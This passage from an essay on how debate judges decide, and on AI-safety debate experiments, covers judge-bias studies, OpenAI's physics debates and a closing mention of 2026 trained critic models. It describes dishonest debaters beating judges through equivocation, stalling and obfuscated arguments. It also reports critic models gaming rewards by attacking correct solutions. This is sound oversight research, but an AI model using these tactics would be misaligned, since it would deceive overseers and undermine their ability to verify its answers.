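| Harris | Emporia | Must every debate be about government policy? | Northwestern didn't show that allowing some exceptions would do serious harm |
| Whitmore | Northwestern | Did refusing to defend a topical plan undermine the debate? | Personal experience could support a topical plan, and policy debate was the more effective way to achieve change |

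Foley accepted that Emporia's model would mean fewer and shallower debates about policy. But Northwestern had argued that deliberation would be better under its own model, when it needed to show that Emporia's model would leave too little deliberation. Northwestern also hurt its case by asking for a vote to affirm that public policy debate is a relevant and powerful force for change, because a judge could agree with that and still accept Emporia's position. Foley thought that if either team had spent another 30 to 45 seconds on whether the models could be combined, the vote count could have changed substantially.

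Harris was an unlikely judge to vote for Emporia. He believes that affirmatives should defend the resolution, and he had judged Emporia against Northwestern three times in two seasons, voting for Northwestern each time. According to his University of Kansas staff biography, *Dr. Scott Harris*, he came second in a vote for the best judge of 2010–2019, so inexperience is a poor explanation for his decision. Harris writes that he would most likely have voted for Northwestern if it had argued more fully that exceptions would multiply and crowd out debates on the topic. Northwestern instead gave more weight to global warming, claiming that even a 1% chance of affecting it mattered because the stakes included extinction. Harris thought the chance that a handful of debates would affect warming was far below 1%.

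Emporia quoted a writer named Johnson on how performance can help marginalised people control how others see them. Foley and Harris took this as support for debates that challenge debate itself, whereas Whitmore thought it supported Northwestern's view that personal experience can inform a case for a policy. Whitmore also thought Emporia never properly explained what opponents were supposed to argue against it.

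Harris admits that he could have written a ballot for Northwestern, and says that being in the majority doesn't make him right. Close decisions are common at this tournament. In 2025 the eventual champions from Binghamton won their first three elimination rounds 4–1, 4–1 and 3–2, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025).

Harris knew that one factual claim in the final was false. Emporia had said that at the awards banquet white people stood to applaud white debaters and black people stood for black debaters, but Harris had been there and had stood for Emporia himself. He doesn't give the claim as a reason for his vote, so the ballot isn't evidence that a falsehood won the championship. But he doesn't describe penalising Emporia for it either, and he sees his role as declaring who won the arguments.

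The teams argued about how people should debate instead of whether the government should support energy production, so the three ballots don't settle the energy question. The judges gave reasoned but conflicting answers about how people should debate.

### The case for procedural arguments

Although he voted for Emporia, Harris defends topicality at length. After judging a Harvard case on "eco-pedagogy" earlier that season, he realised that he could stay up all night preparing a response to it, and asked himself why he should have to. He argues that without limits on the topic, students and coaches would have to prepare for an endless range of cases.

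Preparation matters for truth as well as fairness, because a team that has researched a plan is more likely to spot a false claim about it than a team hearing the plan for the first time. A topicality rule can therefore make arguments about the merits more reliable over a season, even though it can stop a judge from reaching the merits in one round.

Harris also points out that wording has consequences outside debate. He recalls a Kansas team's case about a misplaced comma in a law. The comma had led some districts to jail people for two days without formal charges.

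Harris rejects the complaint that Northwestern used framework to avoid Emporia's argument. Emporia had asked the judges to reward whichever team made debate a home, and Northwestern answered with a competing account of what debate should be. He considers this a direct reply and faults only how Northwestern carried it out.

A more basic defence is that policy debate was never meant to certify truth. In switch-side debate, teams support the resolution in some rounds and oppose it in others so that they learn to argue both sides. In 2013, Georgetown's top-seeded team argued both sides of the energy resolution and won all eight of its preliminary rounds, taking all 24 judges' votes. The plans varied between rounds, so its wins on opposite sides don't strictly contradict each other, but nobody would treat its record as evidence about energy policy.

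Some judges want debate to aim at truth. Gary Harmon, for example, calls argumentation a search for "probable truth" and thinks debaters should use procedural arguments only when there is abuse. But a judge who sees the job as Harris does can vote for the weaker position because its defenders argued better, and still have judged the round correctly. AI debate can't be defended this way, because its designers need the verdict to favour the true answer.

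## What studies of debate judges have measured

Researchers have hardly measured how often a definition decides a debate round, though debaters and coaches can describe many such rounds. Most of the evidence that definitions sway judges comes from rulebooks, ballots in a few well-known rounds and judges' own statements about how they vote. The only ballot count that seems relevant comes from a study of 45 ballots at one tournament, which has a single sentence about definitions. Nobody appears to have published a count of wins on topicality, theory or framework over a season.

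Rules and testimony do show that such wins are possible. NCFCA, a Christian speech and debate league in the US, tells judges that debaters may persuade them to use any reasonable method of deciding a policy round. A team may therefore openly argue for criteria that suit its case. Corbit bases his criticism of judges' feedback on a single championship final and recommends quantitative research as a follow-up.

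### Reasons judges give

The 45 ballots come from a New York City league for Public Forum, a US school format. Many of its judges are lay judges, meaning people with little or no debate experience. The resolution was about whether missile defence was in South Korea's interest. In DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?*, a writer who works with the league sorted the ballots by the main reason each judge gave:

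| Main reason for the decision | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the resolution was true, given the arguments in the round | 23 | 51% |
| Public speaking, such as confidence and eye contact | 12 | 27% |
| Quality of argument, such as evidence and reasoning | 10 | 22% |

The writer had expected speaking to come first. "A couple judges" paid close attention to definitions and framework. If that means two ballots, it is about 4% of the total, and a judge can pay attention to a definition without deciding the round on it. But none of the three categories was for definitions, so a ballot decided on a definition would have been counted in one of the others.

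The study lists several limits. Only one person sorted the ballots, some judges had debate experience, and many judged more than one debate. The organisers also told judges to pick winners based on the arguments and to reward good speaking with speaker points, which may explain why speaking came second. Framework arguments are more common at national tournaments than at local ones like this one.

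In a 1959 survey reviewed in *A Factor Analytic Study of the Evaluation of College Debates* (Steinfatt, 1966), Giffin asked tournament judges what had influenced their decisions. In order of importance, they named case, evidence, refutation, analysis, delivery, organisation and language. Definitions are not on the list, though judges could have counted a dispute over definitions under "case" or "analysis".

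Roever, also covered in Steinfatt's review, came closest to checking judges' stated views against their ballots. Roever compared how often judges mentioned each criterion in a questionnaire with how often they used it on completed ballots, and found correlations above 0.90 in both 1957 and 1958. But these totals can match even when individual judges don't do what they say. If one judge claims to vote on evidence but votes on delivery, and another does the reverse, each criterion still gets one mention and one vote.

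A better test would compare each judge's survey answers with that judge's ballots over the next season. The answers could come from *2025 CX State Judges* (2025), for which the University Interscholastic League in Texas again asked judges how often they vote on topicality, and also whether they consider communication skills or the resolution of substantive issues more important.

Rating forms have a different weakness, because factor analysis of the ratings cannot find the influence of definitions if the form has no item about them. As Steinfatt points out, factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, can only rearrange the data that researchers put in. Sally Ann Webb, whose 1964 study Steinfatt also reviews, asked judges at three high-school tournaments to rate speakers on 30 items and received completed forms for 138 of 621 debates. In most of her factor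 analyses, she found four groups of items: argument, apparent character, delivery and vocal correctness. Steinfatt also notes that judges sometimes give the losing team more points than the winner because they think one item, such as analysis, matters much more than the others.

### How far judges agree

If judges often disagree about the same debate, there may be more room for a definition to tip the result. Weaver (1977), in *An examination of debater and judge perceptions in debate*, surveyed 380 debaters and 95 judges at seven college tournaments, and found that debaters and judges tended not to see the decision the same way. Weaver measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

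κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But debaters' loyalty to their own side can lower kappa even if the judges are excellent. If every debater believes their own team won, half of them agree with the judge, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

Winebrenner's *A Quantitative Comparison of the Evaluative Criteria Employed By Participants and Critic-Judges* (1972) found considerable evidence for a different explanation, that debaters and judges both apply criteria objectively but have no agreed procedure for doing so. If this is right, fair-minded people can reach different verdicts on the same arguments.

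Comparing judges with each other avoids the problem of loyalty. When a five-judge panel splits 3–2, four of its ten pairs of judges agree, one fewer than coin flips would produce on average. The 2012 National Debate Tournament final split this way, according to Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012), and so did the finals of 2001 and 2013. But these examples are hand-picked, and finals usually match strong teams, so judges probably agree more often in ordinary rounds. Little research exists on agreement within panels. *Inter-Judge Agreement* is an exception, but it covers individual speaking events at two national tournaments in 1990, where contestants have no opponent whose definitions they could dispute.

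Despite these disagreements, results are far from random. *A Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy of Win-Loss Records, Speaker Rank Totals* (Gist, 1979) analysed 929 debates from the 1977–78 season and found that teams' win-loss records and speaker rankings predicted who would win, but the records of their past opponents did not. Judges must therefore be responding to something lasting about the teams, which could be good research and reasoning or skill at persuading judges, including skill with definitions.

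### Judges' own opinions

Scott (1954), in *The Objectivity of Debate Judges*, tested debaters' common complaint that judges vote for the side they already agree with. At a 1951 tournament at the University of Nebraska, 44 college coaches gave their opinion of the debate question when they registered, then made 158 decisions and gave debaters 632 ratings. Scott ran 85 statistical comparisons and concluded that the coaches' opinions had no significant effect on their judging, even when he compared groups with strongly opposed views. Less experienced judges gave more very high and very low ratings but seemed just as objective.

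Scott called this strong but not conclusive evidence, because it came from one group of judges at one tournament. The sample was also too small to rule out moderate bias. For example, if judges who favoured the affirmative's position had made 60 of the decisions, the affirmative could have won 37 of them without a statistically significant departure from an even split.

### Sex and home region

Larger studies have found differences in results by sex. Emma Pierson, writing in the Monash Debating Review (2013), analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 13 European championships and one world championship in British Parliamentary debate. Men scored 1.2 points higher per round on average. Each extra year of experience was worth about 1.8 points, so the gap equalled about eight months of experience. Men had more experience, which probably explained some but not all of the gap.

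Pierson found no individual judge with a statistically significant gender preference after correcting for the number of judges tested. But among the 17 judges who scored debates at both the European and world championships in 2013, those who favoured men more at one tended to do so at the other. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

Women also scored 0.6 points above their own tournament average on nine motions about gender. They may have known more about these subjects, or judges may have given them more credit for the same arguments. Pierson notes that researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from scores alone, and recommends experiments that change the speaker's gender but keep the speech identical.

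Trice (2001), in *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate*, examined wins as well as scores. The study used about 2,900 records, each for one debater in one debate, from 12 US college policy debate tournaments between 1996 and 2000. Trice included only rounds that paired teams with similar results. Men won 53.7% of their debates, and women won 46.3% of theirs.

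Trice then controlled for talent, using speaker points and the result of the sampled round. These controls are imperfect because the speaker points came from the judges whose fairness was in question. The remaining gap between men and women was about a third of a win over eight debates. (Trice's averages imply a coding of −1 for women and 1 for men, so the gap is twice the reported coefficient of 0.172.) Trice takes the standardised coefficient, 0.093, to mean that a debater's sex explains 9% of the variation in records, but squaring it gives a better rough estimate of under 1%. The judge's sex made no significant difference to win-loss records.

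Home region may have a larger effect. In the same issue of the Monash Debating Review, Kate Falkenstein examined early elimination rounds at the world championships in Manila and Berlin, where two of the four teams in each debate advance. On panels with at least two judges from one team's region and none from another's, the well-represented teams advanced 64% of the time and the unrepresented teams 20%.

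One possible explanation is that strong debating regions produce both better teams and more judges. Falkenstein tested this for Berlin by including teams' seeding and region in a regression. Only the presence of a regional judge whom the organisers had selected for experience predicted the result. She also found that lower-seeded teams won places 40% of the time with a judge from their region and 25% of the time without one, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance.

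Falkenstein doubts that judges deliberately favor teams from their own region. If they did, teams with two judges from their region should advance more often than opponents with one, but in 26 such match-ups in Berlin each side advanced exactly half the time. She thinks judges are more easily persuaded by familiar arguments and styles, and that a team with no judge from its region may have nobody to defend it when the panel discusses the debate. Familiarity might also make one definition seem more natural than another, but she did not test this.

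### Why competitive results can't show that a falsehood won

None of these researchers could have shown that a judge chose a falsehood, because competitive motions seldom have a known answer and organisers assign the sides. If the affirmative won 60 of 100 debates on a motion, that would not show the motion was true, because the affirmative side might have been easier to argue or might have been assigned to the stronger teams.

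On its *World Schools Debate Ballot*, the National Speech & Debate Association asks judges to mark down weak arguments even if the other team misses the weakness, but to keep their personal beliefs and specialised knowledge out of the decision. A judge who knows the right answer may therefore vote for the wrong one and still follow the instructions.

Some factual claims in a debate have known answers, so a researcher could check them and count how often the team with more false claims wins. But a team can win despite making a false claim, and fact-checking would miss most definitional moves because they leave the facts unchanged.

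### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would use questions with known answers and randomly vary whether a debater makes a definitional move. The library example from earlier, where loans fell but the number of different titles rose, shows how it could work:

1. Researchers collect many questions that have one answer on the ordinary reading and another on a strained reading. A separate group of people says what each question ordinarily means, so the researchers don't have to decide this themselves.
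2. They write two versions of a debate on each question. In one, the debater defending the wrong answer argues plainly, for instance by claiming that this year's loan figures leave out a busy month. In the other, the same debater says that "more books" means more titles. The rest of the debate is identical, and the two passages match in length and style.
3. They randomly assign each judge one version of each debate.
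4. Each judge gives a verdict, explains what they took the question to mean, and answers a few questions about the facts.

The effect of the move is

D = P(wrong verdict | definitional move) − P(wrong verdict | plain argument).

Suppose judges choose the wrong answer 20% of the time after the plain argument and 30% after the definitional move, a D of 10 percentage points. Researchers would need about 290 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 5-point difference, they would need about 1,090 on each version. They would need more if each judge gave several verdicts, because those verdicts would not be independent. Scott's tournament had only 158 decisions.

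The questions after the verdict help explain any mistakes. If a judge understood the loan figures but thought the question was about titles, the definition probably caused the error. If the judge thought loans had risen, the error came from misunderstanding the facts.

Researchers could add versions in which the opponent objects to the definition, or in which the debater defending the right answer makes the definitional move. They should also ask half the judges which answer is true and the other half who argued better. If definitional moves worked only when judges were deciding who argued better, experience from competitive debate would be a poor guide to AI debate.

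This experiment would measure how much a move helps, but not how often debaters would use it. If debaters defending wrong answers used the move in one debate in ten, and it raised the chance of a wrong verdict in those debates by 10 percentage points, it would add one wrong verdict per hundred debates. The actual number could be higher, because skilled debaters would save the move for questions where it works best.

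Researchers need records of ordinary debates to count how often debaters dispute definitions and how often judges mention those disputes in their decisions. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out that existing datasets rarely combine what debaters said, the evidence they used and the judge's reasons. They propose collecting all three together and using them to study framing, among other influences on judges. Researchers would still need an experiment to measure how disputing definitions affects decisions, because teams may do it when the rest of their case is weak, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

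## OpenAI's physics debates of 2019 and the ambiguity problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles to find out whether honest debaters would beat dishonest ones. Unlike most competitive debate motions, these puzzles have known answers, so it was possible to tell whether a false answer had won. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by changing what their words meant. The team devised a cross-examination rule to stop them.

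### People in place of AI systems

People who understood the physics stood in for capable AI systems, and people who knew less acted as judges. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a hired physicist. Paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that get honest answers out of a human expert might also work on AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

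In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and tried to mislead the judge. The team wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team liked these puzzles partly because they use concepts that confuse the judge, as the work of an advanced AI system might.

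At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the debates to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with how well judges did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably get the right answer.

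The team then gave up on statistical comparisons and worked by trial and error. It ran debates, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, changed the rules and tried again. This was faster, but as a result Barnes and colleagues give no win rates for either side. Their account is good evidence that certain tricks can work on careful judges, but readers can infer little from it about how often they do.

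### How dishonest debaters escaped

AI debate relies on the honest debater's ability to steer the argument to the opponent's mistake. In the free-text debates, honest debaters often couldn't do this. A dishonest debater could ignore a question and repeat the most persuasive part of their case in new words, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debater had answered.

Dishonest debaters also pretended not to understand. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then added a question of their own. Barnes and colleagues say this debater was stalling and trying to take control of the discussion. But the question about overall density is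 sensible, and a judge who doesn't know the debater's motives would have trouble telling it apart from an honest request for clarification.

A dishonest debater could mislead the judge without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making true claims that led to the wrong answer. In the iceberg problem, for example, a debater could focus the judge on how far the ice sinks as air escapes from it. The ice does sink, but the water level depends on the iceberg's weight, which hardly changes. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the dishonest debater's case than when they presented their own.

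The team replaced free text with a structured debate. In each round, the debaters simultaneously write their own arguments of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next, narrower round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

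Both sides now had to build a case as well as attack one, and because they wrote simultaneously, neither had the advantage of going last. The team made these changes partly in response to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who worried about an imbalance between attack and defence because policy debate is known to have one.

### One claim with two readings

The stricter rules exposed another problem. A dishonest debater who had to defend one specific claim could still choose what the claim meant. Barnes and colleagues describe an argument of this form:

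1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.
3. Therefore, Y is true.

X is ambiguous. If it means X₁, it is true but doesn't imply Y. If it means X₂, it implies Y but is false.

| Reading of X | Is X true? | Does X imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Yes | No |
| X₂ | No | Yes |

The argument fails on both readings, so this is equivocation. It is hard to beat because the dishonest debater can wait for the challenge before choosing a reading, then claim to have meant X₁ if the honest debater challenges step 1, or X₂ if the honest debater challenges step 2. The structured format makes this easier, because the last round concerns only one of the steps and the judge may never see the two readings side by side.

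Barnes and colleagues compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Here X₂ is the bold claim and X₁ the modest one. The debater in the physics debates can also insist on the bold claim from the start if the opponent attacks only the step from X to Y.

### The iceberg

The team met this problem in a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a bath full to the brim. On an online physics forum, neorich's *icebergs in baths what happens to water level* gives the book's answer, that the bath stays exactly full when the iceberg melts. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows.

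Some invented figures show where the argument goes wrong. Suppose the iceberg consists of 1,000 cm³ of ice weighing 900 g, with a 200 cm³ air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so if we ignore the weight of the air, the iceberg displaces 900 g, or 900 cm³, of water. The air then escapes through a crack and water fills the hole.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
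|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ |
| Air | 200 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Ice and air together | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ |

The ice does sink when the air escapes, leaving only 100 cm³ above the water instead of 300 cm³. But the total volume below the waterline stays at 900 cm³, so nothing spills. When the ice melts, it becomes 900 cm³ of water and fills exactly the space it had displaced.

Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, X is true, because the volume rises from 700 to 900 cm³. But the water doesn't spill, because the ice has only replaced air. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make a full bath overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase.

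The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement, and the whole object when the honest debater disputed the spill. Both debaters could accept every figure in the table and still disagree.

### Why the judge can't just punish ambiguity

An honest debater could explain to the judge that the opponent had switched the meaning of a phrase, but the explanation had to cover the earlier meaning, the current one, and why the difference mattered. The rules allowed only 250 characters for a whole argument, including the claim it supported. Barnes and colleagues found that these explanations sometimes worked but weren't reliable. They expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

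The honest debater could also ask which reading the opponent meant. That is enough if there are only two readings. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" can be ambiguous in several ways at once. It may or may not include the air bubble, and it may or may not include the air that the iceberg displaces. It may refer to the volume under the water or to the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" can mean two slightly different things because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. Four independent choices between two meanings give 2⁴ = 16 readings, and a question that settles one choice leaves eight. If the debate runs out of space before all four choices are settled, the dishonest debater can still choose among the remaining readings.

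Longer statements would reduce the ambiguity, but debate is supposed to let a judge decide a huge question by looking at a small piece of it. That piece comes without most of its context, and the words are often unclear without it.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against anyone who says something ambiguous, because the honest debater has the same character limit and will be ambiguous too. The judge needs a way to tell whether a debater is using the ambiguity to avoid being wrong.

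### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Beth Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. She told Filan this was unworkable because an opponent could always ask about something that wasn't on the list. In a conversation with Barnes, Chelsea Voss suggested the alternative of asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

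With AI debaters, this kind of cross-examination would work as follows:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent sends the copy a question about the statement, of up to 200 characters. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It hasn't seen the later moves, so it doesn't know which step of its argument the opponent wants to attack.
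4. The opponent can repeat the question perhaps ten times to see whether the answers vary.
5. The opponent attacks whichever step fails on the reading that the copy gave, and can quote the answer to the judge.

A debater's words then mean whatever the debater would have said they meant immediately after writing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same rule as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate so far. This is easy with a language model because researchers can remove the earlier messages from the text the model sees, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, uses the term for a different procedure, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points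 to a single error.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. There are three possible outcomes.

If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increases but disputes the conclusion that water spills. Water spills only if the total volume below the waterline increases, and that volume stays at 900 cm³.

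If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The air escapes instead of sinking with the ice, so the total displacement stays the same.

If the copy refuses to answer or says that neither description is right, the honest debater rephrases the question. If that fails, they quote the replies to show that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this will work. They reason that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But "neither" is sometimes an honest answer, because the phrase has other readings, and the judge would again have to distinguish evasion from clarification.

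A copy could also answer at random, so it helps to repeat the question. If a debater's copies say "only the ice" half the time, the chance that ten copies all give the same answer is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so the honest debater can almost certainly show a contradiction. If they say "only the ice" 90% of the time, the chance of getting at least one "ice and air" answer in ten attempts falls to about 65%, but the honest debater can then plan the attack around the usual answer.

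A debate about prime numbers shows the method without the physics. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round, the claim narrows to five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater says that two of them are "between 5 and 10".

If "between" includes 5, the interval contains two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 is also one of the primes up to 5, so the total counts it twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the interval contains only one prime, 7. When the honest debater asks for a definition using the symbols <, > and =, the other debater answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater can then attack the claim that the interval contains two primes. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

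### Problems with cross-examination

Nobody can copy a person, so the team had to approximate the rule. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about a term can restart the debate from the point where the term first appeared. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In another version, debaters work in pairs. A teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question, so debaters have a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

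A reader commenting on Barnes and colleagues' write-up noticed a way to abuse teams. A debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates would probably give different answers, and then present the mismatch as dishonesty. Another reader questioned the assumption that each AI debater can predict what its copy would say, since two copies of a model might work on different sides of the problem and end up with different information. Someone suggested in reply that both debaters run on the same internal computations, so that each could use the other's results.

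Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught in a contradiction should lose. They argue that this is safe even if the assumption is false, because honesty is the best strategy as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. However, they worry that a model might struggle to learn to be honest if the judge rewards complete honesty but doesn't reliably reward being less dishonest.

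Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no stable solution, so training on it might never settle down. A dishonest debater benefits when its copies agree with each other, but also when it surprises its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move.

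### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers one way to measure what cross-examination adds. The 2018 proposal showed that an ideal debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Barnes and colleagues claim that debate with cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP. This class includes questions whose "yes" answers have proofs too long for anyone to read, provided each step is easy to check. For a question 100 symbols long, the proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

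The gain comes from removing ambiguity. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps ends in a certain result. The honest debater asks what was in the computer's memory halfway through. If the answer is short enough to state in the debate, the honest debater can tell which half contains the error and divide it again. After 100 divisions, one step is left, which the judge can check.

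If the memory's contents are too long to write down, the dishonest debater can only describe them loosely. After a few rounds, each description of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch fits a huge number of exact states. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can pick states that make that half look correct, just as the term "iceberg" could include or exclude the air.

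With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for one digit of the memory at a time. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers accordingly. If it answers consistently, it has in effect committed to the whole state of the memory without writing it down. If it doesn't, the honest debater can show the contradiction.

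The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who correctly checks the final step. It therefore shows that cross-examination can defeat this kind of ambiguity in principle, but it gives little evidence of how well people or real models would do.

### Better answers and misleading combinations

The team continued the experiments in 2020. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges now had five minutes to assess the final round. According to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020), the team chose judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team wanted to exclude both careless judges and those who could solve the puzzles themselves.

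The update also had judges choose the better answer to a question instead of saying whether a claim was true. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty of judging single claims with "the King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false, and a debater could exploit that. A judge who compares answers can prefer "France has no king" without deciding which it is.

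This change also helps against answers that are true only on an unhelpful reading. Daniel Filan is an Australian citizen who grew up in Australia but lives in the United States. In conversation with Barnes, he imagined being asked if he is an Australian by someone who wants to know whether he lives in America. "Yes" would be true but misleading. A judge looking for the better answer can take the purpose of the question into account.

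The "better" standard makes it harder to win on a technicality but easier to win on something other than the facts. Barnes told Filan that a debater could argue that an answer is better because choosing it would lead the judge to act more ethically. She compared this to a policy debate team that argued that favouring its answer would make policy debate more fun and so benefit students. She thought a rule against such arguments would be hard to write because people will also want AI systems to answer questions about what they should do.

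Another change dealt with claims that are true separately but misleading together. In the earlier library example, where loans fell but the number of different titles lent rose from 9,000 to 9,800, a debater who answers yes could claim that the library lent 9,800 titles and that at least 800 of these went unborrowed last year. Both claims are true, but in a structured debate the honest debater has to pick one to attack.

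Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a "meta-debate question" to every round, about which answer to the main question is better given the answers so far. The honest debater can choose it as the subject of the next round and argue that the number of titles doesn't show how many books the library lent. This lets the honest debater object to bad framing, though the judge still has to understand and accept the objection.

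### Obfuscated arguments

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had rules for each of these problems but none for a problem they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is.

Barnes had encountered an example in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The honest answer was that they squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one of the pipes would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

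A dishonest debater can produce such arguments deliberately. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, at least one of these assertions must be false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's logical version, two rounds produce four steps, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds of this pattern would produce 1,024 steps, and a judge who checked one at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

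Long honest arguments can look much the same. The team partly wrote out two honest arguments, which already had about 30 questions each, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. If a judge considers each of 30 necessary steps 99% likely to be right, and the steps are independent, the whole argument is right with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 96% per step, this falls to 29%. The judge would have to tell 99% from 96% on unfamiliar physics to know whether to trust the argument.

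Cross-examination doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because every step can be clear and a copy of the dishonest debater can honestly say that it doesn't know where the mistake is. Such an argument doesn't rely on definitional maneuvering, but it can be just as effective at making a false answer win.

It also undermines the theoretical gain, because real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that in this case debate can establish far less than NEXP. Debate can essentially be trusted only when the debaters could write out the whole argument for a judge to check. Barnes later told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters could win this way, though it had written a number of such arguments and thought they looked convincing. Later protocols, including those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*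 (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), get around the problem for arguments that still hold despite a few small errors.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes readings, but not one who sticks to a strained reading. If the debater in the library case counts titles throughout the debate, every copy of that debater will give the same definition, and the honest debater will have no contradiction to quote.

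OpenAI's 2019 physics debates hardly tested whether debate rewards definitional maneuvering, because Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with one clearly correct answer. While preparing the dishonest side of several promising puzzles, the team realised that the puzzles were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to fix such questions by rewording them, which would also remove the dispute.

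In 2020 the team added a "question-definer", who could tell the debaters what the original question meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, so they had no reason to favour a side. Barnes and Christiano didn't want debates about definitions and considered them mostly a product of the experimental set-up. Adding a question-definer makes sense for a test of physics reasoning, but it removed the hardest definitional cases from the experiment.

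Outside an experiment, the person who asked the question could define it. In the comments on the write-up of the 2019 experiments, a team member was fairly comfortable with letting debaters define their own statements but less sure about the main question, since its meaning might depend on things the asker doesn't know. Another commenter gave the example "Are viruses alive?" The asker may have no particular definition of life in mind, and may learn more from hearing why definitions differ than from a verdict for either side.

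## Two 2026 experiments that trained models to debate mathematics

In 2026, two research teams trained language models to win debates about competition mathematics problems. The problems came with an answer key, so the researchers could check every verdict. In both experiments, a proposer offered a solution and a critic argued that it was wrong. Both teams' critics learned to attack correct solutions. Some demanded more proof, which often won the verdict. Others disputed the wording of the problem, which usually lost the verdict but still earned some reward.

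### A critic that demanded a complete proof

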